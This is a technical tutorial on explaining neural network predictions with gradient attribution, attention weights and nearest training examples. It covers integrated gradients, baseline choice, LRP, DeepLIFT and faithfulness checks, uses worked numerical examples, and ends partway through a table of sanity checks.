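# Explaining neural network predictions with gradients, attention weights and nearest training examples

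## What each of the three methods explains

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. No programmer writes the rule a trained network uses to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Nobody can simply read the rule from the weights either, because there are millions or billions of them and each matters only in combination with the rest. Much of the research on explaining networks therefore attempts the smaller task of explaining a single prediction.

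Three methods are widely used to explain a neural network's predictions. Gradient attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to one output. Attention weights, which many networks compute as they run, are the proportions in which one position in a text takes in information from the others. A nearest-neighbour search finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the input. The methods explain different things, but people often use them interchangeably, probably because each produces something that a person can look at and find informative.

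### From a review to a prediction

A network processes its input in layers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write a network with $l$ layers as a chain of functions:

$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\theta_{l-1}, f_{l-2}(\theta_{l-2}, \ldots f_0(\theta_0, x)))$$

Here $x$ is the input and each $\theta$ is the weights of one layer. Every layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the vector of activations it computes is its representation of the input. For text, the network starts with one vector per token, which may be a word or part of a word, and most designs keep one vector per position through every layer. The layers mix information between positions, so after a few layers the vector at the position of "feel" also carries information about the surrounding words.

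The final layers produce a logit for each class, an unbounded score. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a model gives a review a logit of 2.0 for "negative" and −0.9 for "positive". The probability of "negative" is then $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{-0.9})$, or about 0.95. Adding 5 to both logits would not change that probability, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. An explanation of a logit can therefore differ from an explanation of a probability.

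The weights start out random and get their values from the training examples. The network makes a prediction for an example with a known label, and a loss function measures the error. A backward pass then computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training procedure moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. This repeats many times. After training, an ordinary network makes predictions without the examples, so they affect its predictions only through the weights.

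The backward pass used in training can also compute, with the weights fixed, the rate at which a logit changes with each number in the input. Gradient attribution starts from these rates.

### Three questions about one review

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses example sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled film-review sentences. The model in the paper's illustration gives one of them, "we never feel anything for these characters", a 0.95 probability of being negative.

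To find which words would change the score if altered, the analyst takes the gradient of the "negative" logit with respect to the seven word vectors. A word vector can have several hundred entries, so the gradient can contain several hundred rates of change per word. The analyst condenses these into one number per word, for instance the length of the gradient vector, and usually shows the seven resulting scores as shading over the sentence.

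Those scores describe the effect of very small changes. Replacing "never" with "always" changes the word vector by a large amount, and the gradient at the starting point does not necessarily predict the effect. The gradient can be zero even where a single feature determines the class. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal coordinate matters for the class, yet the gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the probability peaks there and a tiny step to either side barely changes it.

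A large gradient does not necessarily mean that an input contributed to the prediction. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes, from saliency, which is the effect the actual input had on this prediction. A model can be highly sensitive to an input that contributes nothing at its current value. Seven separate scores also do not show whether "never" matters alone or only together with "feel anything". Bastings and Filippova favour these methods over attention for finding important words, but they grant that such a set of scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

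**Attention weights show which positions the network drew information from.** In the simplest text classifiers with attention, a single step combines the seven vectors into a weighted sum, so there are seven weights, which add up to 1. Transformers, the design behind current language models, repeat this step in several attention heads in each layer, and each head has a row of weights for every position. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads would produce 144 tables of weights for this sentence, and the analyst has to choose among them or combine them.

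An attention weight gives only the size of a position's share, not its content. It is never below zero, so by itself it cannot distinguish evidence for "negative" from evidence for "positive". It also belongs to a position, which can hold information from other words. If earlier layers moved information about "never" to the position of "characters", a weight of 0.6 there may mostly reflect "never". The weight also describes only one point in the computation, and later layers may amplify or discard the information passed on there. A gradient, as Bastings and Filippova point out, instead covers the whole path from the word vectors to the output.

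**Which training reviews does the network represent most similarly?** The analyst runs every training review through the network, records its representation at a chosen layer, and ranks the reviews by closeness to the one in question. The result is a list of reviews with their labels and distances. If eight of the ten closest are labeled "negative", a "negative" prediction has a conformity of 0.8.

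The list does not show what the reviews have in common. They might share a complaint about lifeless characters, or just their length and the word "we". The list also does not show whether any of the reviews caused the prediction. Madsen and colleagues associate similar examples with the question of which training examples *influenced* the prediction, which depends on what the model would have predicted if someone had removed an example and retrained it. The closest review could easily have no influence if the network learned the same thing from forty others like it.

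Nearest training examples can be good at exposing faults in the data. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) show a network that classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. Its nearest training images also look like sixes but are labelled 0. Shading the input's pixels would not have revealed those labels. Keane and Kenny say this kind of explanation works only if the network is reasonably accurate, the similarity measure reflects what the network computes, the neighbours' relation to the input is not too complicated, and the reader has enough expertise to see the connection.

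The answers to the three questions can differ without contradicting each other. For this review, the gradient might be largest at "never", the largest attention weight might be on "characters", and the nearest neighbour might be a complaint about a documentary that shares no content word with the review. The weight on "characters" does not prove that this word made the model classify the review as negative.

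### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the network above had learned from its training data to give a low rating to any review that mentioned "characters". Shading over "never feel anything" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while shading over "characters" would be faithful even though it would look like a malfunction of the explanation method.

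Which property matters more depends on who is using the explanation. Bastings and Filippova argue that faithfulness matters most to a developer looking for errors, because the model need not agree with human intuition. Faithfulness also matters most where an explanation has legal weight. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. These notices must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and a reason that merely sounds sensible would not meet that requirement.

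Plausibility is far easier to check, since a person only has to look at the explanation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts how the developers of five successive refinements of gradient attribution on images judged their maps by eye. They had no correct map for comparison, and they counted a cleaner picture as progress. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes how this can produce several conflicting explanations of one classification, all of them convincing, with none giving the actual reason.

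Attention weights are appealing as explanations partly because the network uses them to make its prediction, so changing them changes the later steps of the computation. Gradients are computed afterwards, and the network's output is the same whether or not anyone runs a backward pass. Nearest training examples are usually found afterwards too, except in classifiers that use them to make predictions. Papernot and McDaniel's classifier, for example, searches for the closest training points at every layer and uses their labels both to reach its prediction and to estimate how well the training data support it.

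Attention weights are not automatically more faithful than gradients or nearest training examples. A correctly computed gradient is an exact property of the function that the network computes, even though the network never computes the gradient itself. An attention weight is an exact record of one step. A weight of 60 per cent means, by definition, that the vector at that position made up 60 per cent of the sum. The further claim that the model relied on that word may be false, and testing it takes an experiment. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that a judgement of faithfulness depends on what one takes the explanation to claim about the model. They also show that three accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

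### Where the methods came from

None of the three began as a general tool for explaining large networks, and their early evidence is of quite different kinds.

Baehrens and colleagues introduced their gradient explanations on classifiers that were not neural networks. They differentiated the predicted class probability with respect to the input, working mainly with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known data points. For classifiers without a usable probability, they fitted a smooth approximation and differentiated that. Their main test concerned whether chemicals cause mutations. It used 4,512 test compounds, described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations had positive gradients, and all five known to counteract them had negative ones. The gradients also matched chemists' 1983 report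 that the epoxide group, which makes most compounds more likely to cause mutations, has little such effect in steroids.

This is better evidence than a good-looking picture, because it draws on knowledge from outside the model. But it depends on the model being right. If the gradients had disagreed with the chemistry, the test could not have shown whether the explanation or the model was wrong. Baehrens and colleagues stress that gradients explain the model, which may not capture the true situation.

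Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep networks. They took an image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed the gradient of a class logit with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass. They preferred logits to probabilities because the probability of a class can rise when only the logits of other classes fall, a point that came from a companion experiment on generating images. They tested the maps by using them to locate objects in an image-recognition contest. The error was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, though their network was not given object locations in training. The result is striking for such a simple method, but it is a weak test of faithfulness because it rewards a map for covering the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around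 them, a faithful map would cover the water and lose points.

Attention was introduced to improve machine translation. Earlier networks encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that keeps one vector per source word and computes a new weighted sum of them for each word it produces. On English-to-French translation, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

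The attention weights gave a view into the network as a by-product. A grid plot of the weights paired "zone" in "zone économique européenne" with "Area" in "European Economic Area", although the word order is reversed. For the French article "l'", the network drew on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the article's form depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four such grids and found that they agreed with intuition, which shows that the weights were plausible. Each source vector already contained information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words, so even then a weight on a position was not a weight on one word alone.

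Explanation by neighbours is the oldest of the three methods. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using a trained model as a measure of distance to find the training cases most similar to the one being explained, with medicine in mind. According to Keane and Kenny, the system used a small network to predict whether pneumonia patients would die, and compared patients by the Euclidean distance between their hidden-layer activations. In the same year, a Korean group also combined networks with stored cases. They set each input feature to zero, measured how much the network's output changed on average over the training data, and weighted the features accordingly in an ordinary neighbour search. This used attribution to find neighbours, so the methods were already being combined in 1999.

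Keane and Kenny note that Caruana and colleagues reported no detailed results and no user trials. Later work added little of either. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, found 34 papers that paired a network with stored cases for explanation, and counted fewer than five adequate user tests in everything they examined.

### Matching a question to a method

People usually want to know whether the model used a certain word, or whether its training data included anything like this input. The model's own probability is a poor guide to the second question. Papernot and McDaniel note that a network may split its probability evenly between two classes because the input is ambiguous, or because nothing in training resembled it. Their neighbour-based measure of support stayed below 10 per cent on distorted images and on images from classes missing from the training data, while an ordinary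 network still gave probabilities of 20 to 50 per cent. A neighbour search always returns a nearest example, even for gibberish, so the distance from the input to the examples matters as much as which examples it returns.

Attention weights and gradients can both help answer a third question, where a name in the output came from. Attention seems the natural choice because copying requires moving information from one position to another, but Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 comparison on translation in which gradient-based methods matched source words to translated words better than attention weights did. A heavy attention weight on a name in the prompt also doesn't show that the model copied it from there, because the model may have learned the name in training.

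| Practical question | Method that addresses it | Evidence needed before believing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model use this word? | Gradient attribution | The scores change when random weights replace the learned ones. Deleting or replacing the word moves the logit as the score predicts, and the altered sentence still reads like ordinary text. |
| Has it seen anything like this? | Nearest neighbours | The distances are no larger than those for ordinary unseen inputs. Similar examples turn up at other layers and under other measures of distance. |
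| Where did this copied name come from? | Attention weights | Changing the name at the attended position changes the name in the output. Blocking attention to that position stops the copying. |
| Would the prediction differ without this training example? | None of the three; this is a question about influence | Retraining without the example, or an estimate of influence that someone has checked against retraining. |

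## Computing a gradient attribution

Two analysts can run gradient attribution on the same prediction and get quite different scores, because the procedure involves several choices that a finished heatmap doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the scores have meaning only relative to those choices and that every study should report them. The analyst chooses, in order, an output to explain, the input units to score, the rules of the backward pass, and a way to condense the result. Some methods also need a baseline, which is a reference input to compare with the actual one.

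### Choosing the output and the input units

The backward pass starts from a single number. For a classifier this is usually the logit of the predicted class, but it can also be the log-probability of that class or the difference between two logits. With logits $z$ and probabilities $p$, the gradient of the log-probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

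The last term is an average of the gradients of all the logits, so shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the log-probability. With two classes, the expression reduces to $(1-p_c)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. The film review from the previous section had logits of 2.0 and −0.9, which makes $1-p_c$ about 0.05. Explaining the log-probability would therefore rank the review's words exactly as the logit difference does, with scores about a twentieth of the size. With more classes, the rankings can differ, and the difference between two logits is the natural choice for explaining why the model scored one class above another.

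A language model produces a new set of logits for every token it generates, so there are many more candidates for the quantity to explain. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's Captum software library handles this. By default, the library explains the text that the model would most likely generate. If the user supplies a text, it explains the sum of the log-probabilities of that text's tokens. The user can also write a function of the logits to explain, such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across tokens.

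The choice of target can change an attribution a lot. In one example, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the continuation lists golf, hiking and cooking as his interests. The parts of the prompt were scored with Shapley value sampling, which switches features on in random orders and averages the effects, but a gradient method would also require choosing a target. "Palm Coast" scored 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to about −0.07, so a single score for all three hobbies would have made the city look almost irrelevant.

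For an image, the input units are usually pixels. For text, the software takes the gradient with respect to the token vectors, also called embeddings, because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed by a small amount. When a tokeniser splits a word, as in Miglani and colleagues' example of "spending" becoming "sp" and "ending", adding the pieces' scores gives a score for the word, provided the scores are signed.

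### From the backward pass to a score

The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Suppose unit $j$ in one layer computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$ and then applies a nonlinear function, $x_j = f(z_j)$. A small change in $x_i$ changes $x_j$ at the rate $w_{ji} f'(z_j)$. The rate for the whole network is the product of these rates along each path from input to output, summed over all paths. Many networks use the ReLU for $f$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 or 0, so the backward signal passes only through units that were active.

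The result is the plain gradient. If $S_c$ is the chosen output, each input value $x_i$ receives the score

$$R_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

These rates of change can serve as attributions because a smooth function is almost linear near any given point, and the rates are the coefficients of that linear approximation. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute values of the rates. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object that taking absolute values hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

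A word's score also depends on how the analyst combines the rates into one number. Suppose its embedding is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −4). The length of the gradient is 5, which is the fastest rate at which a small movement of the embedding could change the output. Multiplying each rate by the matching embedding value and adding the products gives 3 − 4 = −1, a signed score that depends on the word's actual embedding. The word looks important by the first method and mildly negative by the second, and many published heatmaps don't make it clear which one the software used.

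The second summary is known as gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Ancona and colleagues use a linear model of two investments to explain the reason for the multiplication. In the model, capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with spare money should put it into the second. If she holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, though, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000. This is the difference between sensitivity and saliency from the previous section. Ancona and colleagues call the gradients local scores and the contributions global scores, and consider global scores more useful as an explanation.

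### Reducing noise

Plain gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. Training rewards a network for classifying correctly and not for having smooth gradients, so the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that people cannot tell apart. *SmoothGrad* (2017) proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the input:

$$R_i^{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_i(x+\delta_k), \qquad \delta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

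The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the recommended settings as about 50 copies and a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. The same averaging works with almost any gradient method and requires one backward pass per copy. The original evidence for averaging was that the maps looked more coherent.

A larger $\sigma$ gives a smoother map, but the map describes a larger neighbourhood of the input and so reflects the input itself less closely. Some of the noisy copies are also not valid images. A black pixel is already at the lower limit of the valid range, so half of its noisy values fall below that limit. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that up to 12.6 per cent of almost every SmoothGrad map is noise that the method itself adds through these out-of-range samples. Researchers also don't fully agree on why SmoothGrad works. The review *Gradient based Feature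 Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an analysis that concluded SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

**Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level speckle by stopping the backward pass early.** It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. *Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient over the $Z$ locations of each map to get one weight per map, and then adds the weighted maps:

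$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 6 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 in the first corner and −1.2 in the second. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero because the aim is to show support for the class. The software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image. The result is coarse but free of speckle, and it doesn't show evidence against the class.

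Even a clean map can be hard to interpret. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog next to a book. A network classified the photograph as a greyhound with a probability of 35 per cent, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the area around the book. The network may have relied on the book, or Grad-CAM may have failed, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

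A more basic problem affects all the methods so far. Consider a function that adds two inputs but never exceeds 1:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

A small network can compute $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ can represent two words, either of which is enough to make a review negative. At the point (1, 1), the output is 1 and is saturated, meaning that small changes to either input don't affect it. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input.

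Removing one input at a time doesn't help, since $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,0)$ are both 1. SmoothGrad barely helps. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the noise level is 0.2, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 falls in the region where the gradient isn't zero, so each input scores about 0.0002. Yet removing both inputs would change the output from 1 to 0, so a score of zero for each explains the output poorly.

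*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradients it meets on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The output is $2\alpha$ until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 1 gives each input a score of 0.5.

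The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Completeness holds for any differentiable network, and for ReLU networks, because adding up the rates of change along a path recovers the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. A score of 0.5 is half a unit of the output, whereas a plain gradient of 0.5 is a rate of change. Integrated gradients also gives a score of zero to any input that never affects the output, a property called dummy (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022).

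Completeness doesn't make an explanation correct, however. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would also add up to 1.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients scores describe a difference from the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores even when the function and the input stay the same. In the example, a baseline of (0, 0.8) produces an output of 0.8, which leaves a change of only 0.2 to explain. The output stops rising a sixth of the way along the straight line to (1, 1). The first input moves by 1 and scores 0.167, and the second moves by 0.2 and scores 0.033. With a baseline of (1, 0), the output is already 1 and both scores are 0.

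For images, the common baseline is a black image. A black pixel has the value 0 in both the input and the baseline, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 and the pixel scores 0 whatever its gradients are. If a classifier recognises a magpie by its black wings, integrated gradients with a black baseline still gives the wings a score of 0. A white baseline would have the same effect on the white belly, and an average-coloured baseline would have it on average-coloured pixels.

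Gradient times input also gives every pixel with value 0 a score of 0, because it multiplies by the pixel value. Both methods do this because they treat 0 as absence. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment that added a constant to every image and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but attribution maps changed. Integrated gradients would give the same scores for the original and adjusted networks if the analyst shifted the baseline along with the images.

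Averaging over many baselines partly solves this problem. Expected gradients draws baselines from the training data, so no single colour always scores zero. The scores then explain the difference between the output for this image and the average output over the baseline images, which may not be the comparison the analyst wants.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. No word has that vector, so the model's response to it may reveal little about the effect of missing words. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". For the review "we never feel anything for these characters", the baseline could replace "never" with "always". The other six words would score zero, and "never" would receive the entire change in the output. Those zeros wouldn't mean that the other words don't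 matter, because this baseline only tests the difference between "always" and "never". Even with this baseline, the straight line between the two word vectors passes through points that don't represent any word.

### The path and the number of steps

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. For any path $\gamma(\alpha)$ between them the general formula is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

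Suppose the path from (0, 0) raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then raises $x_2$. The output rises from 0 to 1 during the first stage, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1. During the second stage the output is already at its limit, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0. These scores satisfy completeness, as 0.5 and 0.5 do, but they differ even though the function treats both inputs the same way. The straight line moves both inputs together, so inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores when their baseline values are also equal.

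A computer also has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. With three steps in the example, and the gradient measured at the end of each, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Each input then scores a third, and the total is 0.67 instead of 1. Five steps give a total of 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. An analyst can use completeness as a check and add more steps if the scores don't add up to the output change. Recent image studies often use 200 steps, so integrated gradients takes about 200 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Individual scores can still be inaccurate when the total matches, because errors can cancel.

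### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Some methods instead make a single backward pass with altered rules. The simplest alterations concern the ReLU. A deconvolutional network blocks negative gradients at each ReLU and ignores whether the unit was active. Guided backpropagation, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe it, blocks the signal if the gradient is negative or the unit was inactive. For four units the rules work out as follows:

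| Input to the ReLU | Gradient arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing negative signals makes the maps sharper, but the numbers that reach the input are no longer rates of change of the network's output and are not guaranteed to describe the network. Guided backpropagation later failed a randomisation test.

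Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output value backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed to the units above it. Its $\epsilon$ version adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every unit's activation. It then distributes the difference between the two outputs backwards, in proportion to the differences in the units' inputs. The first DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), required the contributions to add up to the output difference, a property also called completeness.

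Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods amount to an ordinary backward pass with one substitution. Wherever the chain rule uses the slope $f'(z)$ of a nonlinear function, $\epsilon$-LRP uses the ratio $f(z)/z$. DeepLIFT, in its standard form, uses the average slope between the baseline value $\bar z$ and the actual value:

$$g_{\text{LRP}} = \frac{f(z)}{z}, \qquad g_{\text{DeepLIFT}} = \frac{f(z)-f(\bar z)}{z-\bar z}$$

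An analyst can implement LRP or DeepLIFT in standard software by overriding the gradient of the nonlinear functions, then multiplying the resulting gradient by $x_i$ for LRP or by $x_i - x'_i$ for DeepLIFT.

For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, the same as the slope. So $\epsilon$-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in a network with only ReLUs, and it has the same problem with saturation. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by using the average slope between the baseline and the actual input. In the example, the hidden unit receives 1 at the baseline and −1 at the actual input, so its output falls from 1 to 0. The average slope is 0.5 even though the slope at the input is 0, so DeepLIFT gives the input a nonzero score.

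| Method, applied to $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, or $\epsilon$-LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integration from (0, 0), $x_1$ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

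None of these rows correctly predicts the effect of every removal. A score of 0.5 suggests that removing $x_1$ would halve the output, but it would change nothing. A score of 0 is right about that but wrong about the effect of removing both inputs. One number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, $\epsilon$-LRP, DeepLIFT and one-at-a-time removal can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

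The choice of nonlinear function matters for LRP. A sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, equals 0.5 at zero. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is about 0.25, but $f(z)/z$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that $\epsilon$-LRP then concentrates its scores on a few inputs and fails to produce meaningful maps.

A different weakness of DeepLIFT is that it can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For nonnegative inputs, the original network's function, $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$, can be rewritten as $1-\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(1-x_1)-x_2)$. At the point (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives the inputs scores of 0.67 and 0.33 in the original network but 0.5 and 0.5 in the rewritten one. Integrated gradients gives 0.67 and 0.33 for both, because it uses only the function's gradients, not the steps a network takes to compute it. This property is called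 implementation invariance. How much its absence matters depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its output might accept different scores for networks with different internal steps.

### What transformers change

DeepLIFT also fails when a network multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2 instead of the output difference of 1, which violates completeness. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

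This matters for transformers because each attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. The softmax that produces the weights can also saturate. When one weight is close to 1, the gradient through the softmax is close to 0, so a plain backward pass shows little about why the head attended to that position.

Current versions therefore add rules for the parts of a transformer. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) list several in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*: AttnLRP, which extends relevance propagation to attention; LibraGrad, which rebalances gradient flow through the network; and DAVE, which decomposes the gradients of transformers that process images. They caution that modified backward passes need careful interpretation. Their own method keeps the exact gradients, and they suggest combining it with LibraGrad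 in future work.

When a model generates text, each new token needs its own attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, note that noise can accumulate across these steps. Their method explains the logit of each next token and combines gradients with attention weights.

### Repairs proposed in 2026

Several methods from 2026 still integrate gradients but change the path, the baseline or the weighting. The three discussed here were developed and tested mainly on image classifiers.

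In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that speckled maps come from the straight path between baseline and image, which adds outlines and fine texture at the same rate. Networks respond erratically to fine texture. Their method applies a singular value decomposition to the difference between image and baseline, expressing this grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The new path adds the larger patterns first. A black pixel can now receive a score even with a black baseline, because its value may move away from zero along the path and return to zero by the end.

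Kim and colleagues mainly measure how the model's confidence changes as the highest-scoring pixels are added or removed. With the ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the new path scored 0.34, against 0.16 for the straight line. But an older method that moves from a blurred image to a sharp one scored 0.31, and it did better than the new path on pet photographs with the same type of network. The new path added about 16 per cent to the computing time. They acknowledge that the mathematical case for the path doesn't guarantee faithful scores. In a small trial on text, the method came close to ordinary integrated gradients only with a setting that makes the path nearly straight, which suggests the benefit is specific to images.

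*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image, which is supposed to contain no information, with a target prediction that gives every class equal probability. The method changes the actual image step by step until the prediction is close to that target, and integrates the gradients along the way. This removes the arbitrary choice of a black or grey image. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the reference is whatever image the procedure ends with, and an even prediction can come from conflicting evidence as well as from a lack of evidence.

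Compared with ten existing methods, FRInGe had the best average on five of six networks when tested on how well the sizes of the scores match changes in the model's confidence. The blur-based method did better on the more common measures, which depend mostly on the ranking of pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it may have had an advantage because those tests also removed information by blurring. FRInGe's maps were less sensitive to small changes in the image than those of integrated gradients on only two of the six networks.

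Myana and colleagues address that sensitivity directly. At each step along the path, their method divides the change in the output among the inputs with a softmax over the squared gradients:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for input $i$, and a larger $\tau$ makes the shares more equal. On average, the maps were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method and matched object outlines about 24 per cent better. Pixel rankings hardly improved, with an average lead of 0.44 per cent in ranking tests on the main ImageNet comparison.

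The formula also gives a reason for caution about that stability. The shares add up to 1, so completeness holds, but an input with a gradient of zero still gets a share because $\exp(0)$ is 1. For example, if $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ is given a third input that it ignores, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, with a baseline of zeros and $\tau = 3$, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend. Ordinary integrated gradients would give the unused input exactly zero. Gradients in a real image classifier have a different scale, so the effect could be larger or smaller. As $\tau$ grows, every input approaches the same share, and the map becomes very stable because it hardly depends on the gradients.

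## Checking that a gradient attribution describes the model

An analyst can compute a gradient attribution for any differentiable network, and the heatmap may look sensible even if the network is untrained. Each check below tests for one specific fault. Only the second requires retraining the network.

| Check | What the analyst does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Replaces the learned weights with random numbers | The map stays much the same |
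| Random labels | Retrains the network on shuffled labels | The map still picks out the object |
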